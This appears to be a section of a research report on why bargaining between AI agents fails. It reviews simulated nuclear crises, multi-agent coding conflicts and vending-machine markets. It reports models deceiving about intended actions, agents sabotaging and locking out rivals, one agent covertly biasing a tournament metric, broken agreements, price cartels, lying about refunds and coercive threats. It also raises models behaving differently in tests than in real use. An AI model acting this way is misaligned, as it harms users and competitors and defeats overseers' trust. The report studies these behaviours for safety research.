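States have different histories and institutions, whereas many AI agents may run on the same underlying model. Hammond and colleagues suggest that such systems may find it easier to reason about one another, which would reduce private information. They might also share a standard of fairness and so avoid incompatible demands. But they would tend to make the same mistakes. A shared mistake about the facts may do no harm to bargaining. If A and B both put A's chance of winning at 0.8 when it is really 0.6, they can still settle. A shared tendency to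 overrate one's own side, however, can prevent a deal. In the original example, A had a 0.6 chance of winning, and fighting would lose A 10 units and B 15. If each agent overrates its own chance by 0.15, A demands at least 65 units and B at least 40, which is more than the 100 units available.

Agents that share a model could also all end up in conflict at the same time. If 100 pairs of states each have an independent 1 per cent chance of fighting, there will almost never be more than five wars. If 100 pairs of agents share a flaw that a rare event triggers, there may be no fights 99 times out of 100 and 100 fights at once the other time. The average is one fight in both cases, so historical rates of war can't show this risk, even if they give the right average for AI systems.

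An agent with backups may care little about losing the machine it runs on. If A therefore counted the damage from fighting as zero instead of 10 units, the bargaining range would shrink from 25 units to 15, and a smaller misjudgment could lead to a fight. Agents with goals of their own also lack voters to hold them to a public promise, which makes private information about resolve a bigger problem. But they would have no careers to advance through a short war, and no domestic opinion to stop them from dividing or sharing something that people would treat as indivisible. An agent acting for a government would be subject to some of that government's political incentives and constraints.

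States have experience with agents whose principals bear the consequences. Baliga and Sjöström mention the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s, where the French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts to strengthen their claims to disputed land. According to the historian Patrice Higonnet, whom they quote, neither government wanted to fight. But local decision makers took unforeseen actions, their forces clashed, and neither government felt able to back down. This seems a closer match for AI agents working on behalf of states than most wars. An agent that acts before reporting to its principal can commit the principal to a demand it would never have made, and can meet a rival agent that has done the same.

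### What studying wars leaves out

Historians write more about wars than about crises that ended quietly, which makes it hard to tell whether a supposed cause of war matters. Suppose that 20 of 200 crises ended in war, and that one side was hiding its strength in 10 of those wars. To tell whether hidden strength made war more likely, we also need to know how often it occurred in the 180 crises that ended peacefully. If it occurred in 90 of them, 10 per cent of crises led to war with or without hidden strength. If it occurred in only 10, the rate was 50 per cent with hidden strength and under 6 per cent without it.

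Even a study that includes settled crises leaves out the many disputes that never become crises. Fearon made this point about deterrence in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002). A state that challenges a country with a strong ally has usually considered the alliance and decided to go ahead anyway. Alliances can therefore look useless in a study of crises, even if they prevent most challenges. Similarly, a record of incidents between AI agents would leave out every attack that an agent considered and rejected.

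One war can also fit several explanations. Scholars have used July 1914 to illustrate preventive war, fear of being struck first and plain ambition. Baliga and Sjöström remark that the argument over Germany's aims shows how hard it is to discern true motives. Historians cannot test these explanations by rerunning the month with one condition changed, such as slower Russian railways. The 2003 invasion of Iraq raises the same difficulty, even though it is recent and many of the people who made the decision have explained their reasons.

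Leaders' explanations of their own decisions are hard to trust. They usually give their reasons after they know how things turned out, and they have an interest in making their choices look defensive or unavoidable. Even a letter from the time may have been an attempt to win over a colleague. AI agents should be easier to study in one respect, since researchers can put the same agent through the same crisis hundreds of times and change one fact.

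### Strikes

Researchers who study strikes and lawsuits have data on thousands of disputes that people settled and thousands that led to a strike or trial. Courts also enforce the agreements, so neither side has much reason to fear that the other will break one after becoming stronger. This makes these disputes a poor way to study commitment problems, but a relatively clean test of how private information causes bargaining to fail.

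In *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, Cramton and Tracy (1992) built a model in which a firm knows how much its workers' labour is worth to it and the union does not. In a simple case, a strike stops all production and leaves the workers with no income, and the two sides would split the value of the labour evenly if both knew it. The union opens by demanding 50. A firm for which the labour is worth 100 accepts and keeps 50. If the labour is worth only 90, accepting would leave the firm with 40, but enduring a strike for a tenth of the contract period and then settling at 45 gives it 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The more profitable firm would get only 0.9 × 55 = 49.5 by doing the same, less than the 50 it gets by accepting, so the union can believe that a firm that endures the strike is the less profitable one.

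In this model, the length of the strike hardly depends on how quickly the two sides can exchange offers. The firm convinces the union by how much production it is willing to lose. Trading a thousand offers a second would not make two AI agents settle any sooner unless they could also prove their limits with smaller losses.

Cramton and Tracy then looked at 5,002 American contract negotiations between 1970 and 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers.

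| Outcome | Share of negotiations | Median length | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 10% | 27 days | 43 days |
| Holdout (work continues under the expired contract) | 47% | 32 days | 63 days |
| Any dispute, including lockouts | 57% | 37 days | 65 days |

How often bargaining fails depends on what counts as failure. Strikes were fairly rare, but more than half of the negotiations ended in some kind of dispute. Holdouts are also wasteful, because workers may do no more than the old contract requires and customers may hesitate to place orders. The number of strikes varied more from year to year than the total number of disputes, mainly because unions switched between striking and holding out. A sudden rise in open conflict between AI agents might likewise mean that they had switched from other kinds of dispute, rather than become worse at reaching deals.

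The evidence that private information explains strikes is mixed. Tracy, in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, studied American negotiations from 1973 to 1977, using swings in a firm's share price to measure how unsure a union would be about the firm's future profits. Cramton and Tracy (2003), in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, report that firms with more volatile shares had more strikes and longer ones. An increase in volatility of one standard deviation went with strikes about 8 days longer, compared with an average of 50 days. Over a longer period, however, they found that the link between volatility and disputes held from 1970 to 1981 and vanished from 1982 to 1989. In Japan, disputes were less common in industries with more industry-specific uncertainty.

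Fernandez and Glazer, in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, show that a union might strike for some time before settling even when both sides are rational and know everything about each other. They think the same could be true of wars. In an older theory of strikes, union leaders know what the firm can pay but their members do not. Leaders who recommended a low offer at once would look like traitors, so they let the members strike until expectations fall. An AI agent could be in the same position if it knew that a rival had made its best offer but could not convince its own principal of this.

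Strikes also let researchers see what happens when a government changes the rules. Every Canadian province has at some time required a cooling-off period before a strike. Cramton and Tracy cite two studies that found no significant effect on how often strikes happened, and one also found no effect on how long they lasted. Their model predicts this because both sides anticipate what will happen after the pause when they bargain. In one of their examples, a firm can sell from its stocks for the first 30 days of a dispute over a three-year contract, and the costs after that still account for 97 per cent of the weight in the wage settlement. A short compulsory delay before an AI agent could attack might therefore do little to solve the problem of private information, though it could still give the agent time to learn of a rival's commitment.

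Limits on what unions could win seem to have reduced strikes more. The first stage of President Nixon's wage and price controls cut the strike rate by nearly 5 percentage points, in a sample where 13.8 per cent of negotiations led to a strike. The model also predicts that a one-off cost of starting a dispute, equal to about 1 per cent of what is at stake, would halve the rate of disputes. If AI agents can start disputes at almost no cost, they may have many more of them.

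### Lawsuits

Very few lawsuits go to trial. Marc Galanter found in *The Vanishing Trial* (2004) that trials decided 11.5 per cent of American federal civil cases in 1962 and only 1.8 per cent in 2002. Judges dismiss some of the other cases or decide them without a trial, so not all of them settle. A 2009 study by Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers found that about two-thirds of cases settled in two federal districts.

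The few legal disputes that reach trial are not representative of all disputes. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, review the research that followed a 1984 article by George Priest and Benjamin Klein. Priest and Klein argued that when the law and the facts clearly favour one side, both parties see this and settle. They predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of the close cases that remain, whatever share of all plaintiffs deserve to win. Wars may be selected in a similar way. If countries usually settle when the outcome looks obvious, most of the wars that are fought will be ones that were hard to predict, and historians will tend to find that somebody misjudged the odds.

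Win rates can also help test for private information. If defendants know whether they are at fault and plaintiffs don't, defendants who are at fault will settle and those who aren't will go to trial, so plaintiffs should lose nearly every trial. If both sides have much the same information but estimate their chances with some error, plaintiffs should win closer to half. Waldfogel (1998), in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, found that trials fit the second pattern. But win rates were lopsided in cases that judges decided before trial, which suggests that private information matters early on. He concluded that early rulings and settlements remove both the likely winners and the likely losers. Shavell (1996) showed that private information is compatible with any win rate at trial, so the test isn't decisive.

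The two explanations call for different remedies in AI systems. Agents that can prove what they know can eliminate private information by sharing it, as litigants often do when they exchange strong evidence before a trial. But if A and B have seen all the same evidence and still disagree about who would win, further inspection will not help. They would need to agree on a forecasting method before they knew which of them it would favour.

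## Testing language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first tests of how language models behave in simulated crises. They report in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), that all five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues found the same year that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

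*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate test. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

### How Payne's game works

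The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has more nuclear warheads, better technology and a cautious young president. State Beta has a much larger army and a premier who is unpredictable, according to the briefing. Seven scenarios set out different causes of conflict between them, such as a deposit of rare minerals or a rising power's challenge to a declining one.

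On each turn, a model chooses one of 30 actions. Eight are concessions or withdrawals, one returns all forces to their pre-crisis positions, 11 apply diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and 10 involve nuclear weapons. Each action has a value from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on cities), but the models receive only written descriptions of the actions, not these values.

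Each turn, the model assesses both sides and predicts what its opponent will do. It then announces an intended action and separately chooses a real one, which may be different. Both sides act at the same time, and neither sees the other's announcement until the turn is over. An announcement therefore comes too late to warn the opponent about the action it describes, though it can affect what the opponent expects on later turns.

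The side that chooses the higher-valued action gains territory, and it gains more when the gap is larger. A lead of five points wins the game outright. If neither side gets that far, the one with more territory at the end wins. A threat against cities counts for much less until somebody has used a nuclear weapon, so using one makes later threats more valuable.

Payne also added accidents. Any action valued at 125 or more, the lowest of which is announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one that is one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learns that it was one. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and although the instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, none did. An admission might have achieved little, since a side that had escalated on purpose could also have claimed it was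 an accident.

### What a deadline changed

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | All games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
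| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

These percentages come from very few games, but the largest changes are unlikely to be due to luck. If deadlines had made no difference to GPT-5.2, the chance of all six of its wins falling among the eight deadline games would have been only about 3 per cent. The figure for Claude's change is the same. However, both changes rest partly on the same six games, in which Claude beat GPT-5.2 all three times without a deadline and lost all three times with one.

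GPT-5.2 avoided escalation in open-ended games even when losing. In the contest over minerals, the side with more territory after turn 15 would get everything, and GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon against a military target, and won. This resembles the reasoning behind a preventive attack, because waiting meant certain defeat. But a player on its last turn faces no retaliation, which is rarely true in a real crisis.

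The deadline games also differed from the others in their scenarios. One briefing said that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and another said that "all options must be considered" to prevent the destruction of the regime. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. The contest over minerals is better evidence that deadlines matter, since its briefing doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 played it only twice. The model won both games, and both reached nuclear use.

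### Announcements, threats and trust

Claude's actions matched its announcements 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 75 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. Claude was most reliable when little was at stake, doing what it had announced in 84 per cent of actions valued below 200. It went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of actions valued from 200 to 500 and 60 per cent of those above 500. Payne thinks Claude was building trust to exploit it later.

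His measure of a match may exaggerate this pattern. For his overall rates, he counts an action as a match if it is within 50 points of the announced one, but the lower actions are close together in value and the higher ones are far apart. A model that announced limited sanctions (20) and carried out air strikes (60) would therefore count as matching, while one that announced a threat against cities (850) and moved up one step to a final warning (950) would not.

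Accidents can also look like deception. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced and chose an action valued at 725, but an accident raised it to 1,000. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as announcing 725 and then striking at 1,000, after 18 turns of building a reputation for restraint.

The models made 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents chose a less aggressive action on the next turn after 27 per cent of them, and stayed at the same level or escalated after 73 per cent. Payne concludes that threats provoke counter-escalation more often than compliance. The 73 per cent figure doesn't quite show this, because it combines opponents who escalated with those who stayed at the same level. If Alpha threatens to retaliate against a nuclear strike and Beta continues its conventional war, the threat may have worked, but it is counted as a failure.

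To tell whether threats helped, we would need to know how often opponents stepped down without being threatened. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to back them up, so the result mostly shows how opponents reacted to one unconvincing model.

Using nuclear weapons rarely made an opponent back down, though Payne's figures vary. In his blog post *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he says opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after tactical nuclear use. In the paper, that figure covers 268 actions, some of which were only nuclear alerts. For actions valued at 450 (limited nuclear use) or more, the paper's main text gives 18 per cent and an appendix gives 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases).

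Payne also concludes that conflict can speed up when both sides find each other credible. The evidence is the three games in which a model played against a copy of itself. The two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear alert. The two copies of Gemini didn't trust each other and reached the nuclear level on turn 1. Three games can't settle the matter, but they fit a simpler explanation that Payne also mentions, which is that the effect of credibility depends on what each side believes the other is willing to do.

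No model chose any of the eight concessions or withdrawals in about 650 choices, even when it was losing. But the models returned all their forces to their original positions 45 times, which would have been a withdrawal for a side that had advanced. Payne's statement that no model ever withdrew is therefore slightly too strong.

### Did the rules cause the escalation?

Neither side in this game can offer a concession in return for anything, and whichever side chooses the lower-valued action loses territory, so a person trying to win might never concede either. Payne ran no games with human players, so the models' choices can't be compared with those of people in the same game. *AI goes nuclear* (2026) reports that a senior researcher at RAND also questioned whether the design encouraged escalation.

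*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the simulation's accidents, which could only make an action more aggressive. Three games reached strategic nuclear war, two of them by accident. Both times GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, but the game ended before the model could explain or reverse the accident. In the third game, Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately.

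The post also objects to news coverage of Payne's finding that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear use, because even the most aggressive model chose actions at or above that level no more than 11 per cent of the time. Both figures can be true, since a game counts if it includes a single nuclear action. The average game had about 31 choices, so if each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being nuclear, about 80 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear choice. Payne's category covers every action valued at 450 or more, including two threats, so the 95 per cent may include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon.

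Models don't escalate under every set of rules. An article in War on the Rocks describes a similar exercise in which two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute set their own aims. They avoided war in the first round and again in the second, after the designers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons.

Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War setting pushed the models into particular behaviour. He replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same country profiles, and that their differences persisted whichever side they played. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters. It doesn't show that their shared tendency to escalate came from the models, since rules that reward escalation could push all three in that direction by different amounts.

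The roles the models played also seem to have had some influence. Payne associates Gemini with the strategy, analysed by Schelling, of appearing dangerously unpredictable. But one of the remarks he uses to illustrate this strategy came from Claude, which was playing the premier described in the briefing as unpredictable.

### Training texts and real stakes

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models are evidence about language models but not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a serious objection to replacing human wargames with such games, but it matters much less for this report, which is about how AI systems would behave.

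Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalate because they learn from published text, which gives a misleading picture of nuclear strategy. The classic books on the subject are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, and express their doubts in private. The explanation is plausible, but neither Panda and Reddie nor Payne tested it by training a model on different texts. If it is right, the same bias could affect a model's advice in a real crisis.

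Payne suggests instead that GPT-5.2's restraint may come from training in which people rate a model's answers and reward harmless ones, and that a deadline can overcome this training without removing its effects entirely. He points out that GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets even in its most aggressive games. He also says that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the cause.

The models had nothing real to lose, which weakens the evidence, though perhaps less than it would with human players. A person knows that a game won't kill anyone, and may behave differently when lives are at risk. An AI system advising a government might receive a similar written description in a real crisis as in a test, and might respond in the same way. But if it could tell the two apart, its behaviour in tests could be a poor guide to its behaviour in a real crisis. Payne's results may also be out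 of date, because the developers of all three models have since released newer ones.

### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, took a simpler approach that allowed far more repetition. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and asked models to recommend a course of action from a fixed list. Seventy-six of the scenarios were about escalation in a crisis, and the rest were about building nuclear weapons, stopping others from building them, and arms control. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to the scenarios. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, with the options in random order.

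In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so in 23 per cent. Almost all of these choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

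GPT-5.2 was in both studies. It rarely recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, yet all of its deadline games against Payne's other models reached tactical nuclear use or beyond. A single recommendation isn't comparable with a whole game, but the contrast shows how much a test's design can affect the impression a model gives.

The benchmark also shows why scenarios should be run more than once. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model on escalation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often.

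Changing the country being advised had a larger effect than changing the wording. Averaged over all eight models, answers included a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when the model advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate for three models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points.

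The language used in a simulation may also affect what models recommend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asks whether a language's cultural associations can strengthen restraint, and notes that Payne ran all his games in English. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese.

A model's behaviour in a crisis didn't predict how it would approach an agreement. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. This may be partly because the models could only choose to cooperate or refuse. When the researchers repeated a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time proposed to cooperate on certain conditions.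 A test that leaves out conditional offers can therefore make a model look less willing to settle than it is.

### What these tests can say about bargaining

Payne's games are most informative about hidden resolve. In one deadline game, after GPT-5.2 had acted with restraint for 18 turns, Gemini wrongly predicted that it would stay below the nuclear level on the next turn. Gemini had plenty of evidence about how GPT-5.2 behaved when it had time to wait, but not about what it would do when it was about to lose.

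The games also show that an agent can invite aggression by being reliably restrained. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2's opponents came to predict that it would not match their escalation, and they exploited this. Agents trained never to escalate may have the same weakness, although the rules gave GPT-5.2's opponents an unusually strong reason to keep escalating.

Evidence about shifting power is weaker. Payne reports that in every game between a rising and a declining power, models reasoned that they had to act before their opportunity disappeared. But in one of these games, Claude's reasoning quoted the scenario as saying that the opportunity might not come again. This shows that a model can reason about a disappearing opportunity when a briefing describes one, but not that it would notice one on its own or reject a workable deal because of it.

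Neither study can test whether AI systems would miss a settlement that both preferred to fighting. The benchmark has no second player. In Payne's game, the players can't propose a division of the territory, make a binding promise or compensate each other for concessions, so the game can't test whether they would solve a commitment problem. They also can't bind themselves to a demand before the other side does, as agents in a commitment race would. Fighting wears down both armies, but only territory decides who wins. For a player that cares only about winning, fighting is therefore no loss in itself, and the bargaining range shrinks to a single point.

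A more direct test could use the original dispute between A and B over 100 units of computing capacity. Two models would exchange offers, and each model's score would be the units it held at the end, after any losses from fighting. If both knew all the numbers, they should settle within the bargaining range. Researchers could then hide from A how much B would lose by fighting, or announce that the odds of winning would change the next day, and measure how much more often the models fought. Quek and Abbink ran similar experiments with people, whose results would provide the human comparison that Payne's study lacks.

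## Testing AI agents that have conflicting tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents could wreck one another's work, whereas the models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises only chose moves from a list.

Anthropic ran three copies of the same model at a time, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held an application's backend, the part that runs on a server, written in Python. Each agent had orders to rewrite the backend, but each was given a different target language. No agent knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic let the agents work for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models. It based the experiment on something it had seen agents do in real use.

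Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to sabotage one another and protect their own work, for example by cutting off a rival's access or disguising their own programs. Anthropic classified a run as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled.

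A truce ended 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not settle, and dozens were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. In many of the successful truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious programs, explained their orders to one another and asked for a human to decide.

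In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce only after one had locked out the others and later restored their access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner.

### Why the agents fought

The fights started partly because the agents didn't know one another's orders. An agent whose work has been reversed can't easily tell whether an attacker did it or a colleague with different instructions. But unlike Japan in 1904, which had good reason to hide its strength, the agents had little reason to keep their orders secret. An agent told to use the programming language Go would have lost little by saying so, and agents could leave messages in the shared code, as many of those that reached truces did. The long fights between copies of Opus 4.6 therefore look more like a failure to consider what the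 other agents were trying to do than a strategic problem. Anthropic also explains them this way.

The orders were also hard to reconcile, because each of the three agents was supposed to move the same backend to a different language. Suppose each agent values its own language at 100 and the others at 0, each is equally likely to win a fight, and the damage from a fight lowers each agent's payoff by 12. Fighting is worth about 21 to each agent, and choosing the language by a fair random draw is worth about 33, so all three should prefer the draw. If an agent doesn't care about the damage, fighting is worth as much to it as the draw, and it has no reason to settle.

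The goals were this rigid only if the agents took their orders literally. Someone who asks for a backend in Go presumably also wants it to work. If all three orders came from the same owner, somebody had made a mistake, and the most useful thing an agent could do was stop and ask.

The agents also had no reliable way to bind themselves to an agreement. An agent that stopped fighting risked being locked out by another, so each had a reason to strike first. Yet almost all the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Copies of one model may find it easier to trust each other, or may share a tendency to back down, so the result doesn't show that Mythos 5 could make peace with an agent from another developer.

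In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a tournament. Each would enter a version of the backend in its own programming language, and the best performer would win. This resembles the lottery that Powell recommends for indivisible stakes, except that the odds depended on what the tournament measured. An agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost and gave up control of the code.

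In the example above, if Rust had an 80 per cent chance of winning the tournament and the other two had 10 per cent each, the tournament was worth only 10 to each of the losers, compared with about 21 from a fight. By accepting it they avoided a fight, but they abandoned their users' instructions under a rule that one competitor had helped to bias. The result might still have suited an owner who cared most about speed, but it would have hurt one who had chosen Go because the staff knew the language. The agents agreed without finding out which of these mattered to their owners.

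### Agreements that did not hold

Agents can also fail to reach a good deal without sabotage. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models divide resources such as wood and stone. Each model earned points from its own projects, which needed particular mixtures of resources and which the other model could not see. Each could send up to five messages before both chose simultaneously what to buy. If together they tried to buy more of a resource than existed, neither scored anything in that round.

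The researchers ran 720 four-round games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used only problems that every model could solve alone when given all the information, so poor arithmetic alone did not explain a pair's failures. They varied how far the agents' interests conflicted. In the most competitive games, if each agent could have earned 100 points with the resources to itself, the two together could earn only about 100.

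The agents tried to buy too much in 24.7 per cent of rounds in the most competitive games and in 6.9 per cent of rounds when their best plans were compatible. In the most competitive games, pairs that could talk earned 63 per cent of the highest possible joint score, compared with 18 per cent for pairs that could not.

With one pair of models, Qwen and GPT-5 mini, Yao and colleagues tested how much hidden information mattered by showing each agent the other's projects before they talked.

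| Measure | Projects hidden | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the pair tried to buy too much | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of the highest possible joint score | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best possible joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds in which an agent abandoned an agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Poor but workable divisions that the pair repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

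Sharing the information reduced the number of failed rounds by about a third. It hardly changed how often an agent agreed to one plan and then followed another, and it made pairs more likely to stick with a mediocre division.

Not every broken agreement in this game was a betrayal. Sometimes the agent that had proposed a division worked out a new one, apparently without referring to its own proposal. Other times an agent switched to a plan that seemed to offer it a higher reward. But if the agreed plan used up a resource, taking more of it left both agents with nothing, so at least some of these decisions were probably mistakes. The figures for abandoned agreements are also less certain than the scores, because a language model labelled the conversations and its labels matched those of human readers only moderately well.

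Agents sometimes broke their word even when doing so hurt them, which a commitment problem can't explain. Enforcing the agreed purchases would still help, but better incentives alone would not help an agent that had lost track of what it promised.

The agents also rarely took turns, which Fearon regards as one way to share something that can't be divided. In games that kept the same projects throughout, the agent with the higher reward changed every round in only 2.2 per cent of four-round sequences. Threatening language appeared in only 2.4 per cent of all rounds, so the study is better evidence about failed coordination than about coercion.

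### Bargaining over real goods

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Claude first interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

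The researchers ran four versions of the market. People carried out the trades from only one of them, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5 and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two of the others, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. The employees didn't know which markets used which models.

People with Haiku did worse than people with Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer and seller both times. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

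People with Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, while people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

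None of this was damaging conflict, and a seller who gets $38 for a broken bike may still be happy with the sale. But the results show that a deal can look successful to everyone even when one side's agent has conceded much more than it needed to. Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on their sale prices after adjusting for higher asking prices. Researchers comparing tough and flexible agents therefore can't assume that telling an agent to be tough will make it tough.

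The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. The experiment shows that agents can trade fairly well in friendly conditions, but not what they would do to a competitor.

### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model's score is the money it has at the end. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 round knew that their competitors were AI systems but not which models they were. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200.

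The agents made agreements about prices and then broke them. In a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose customers want 300 bottles a week and buy from whichever agent is cheapest. If all the agents charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a $65 profit. An agent that drops its price to $2.14 sells all 300 and makes $192 a week until the others respond. Each agent therefore has a reason to undercut the others, so a promise to hold the price needs some kind of penalty for breaking it.

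TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi. Opus 5 therefore seems to have been the least reliable partner, though a model that makes more truces has more chances to break them.

Changes in training seem to have affected this kind of conduct. Andon Labs had found earlier Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, lying about refunds, forming price cartels and using control over a competitor's supplies to dictate that competitor's prices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour, so it removed the training for Opus 4.8.

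Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier deception in the new model. The model still fixed prices, but less often, and it made compellent threats. It warned one competitor to restore its prices or face a price war that the competitor would lose first.

Opus 4.8 was also much easier to exploit. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Its average balance in the single-player simulation was $2,992 at the highest reasoning setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

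Removing the training may not explain all of that fall. At the next lower reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning at the higher setting filled the model's working memory and made it forget more. The two models may also differ in other ways. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the removed training encouraged dishonesty, since Anthropic could study its effects directly, but it doesn't show how much money a business agent loses by being honest.

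The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, started every price cartel in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 came last. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

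### Truces and price-fixing

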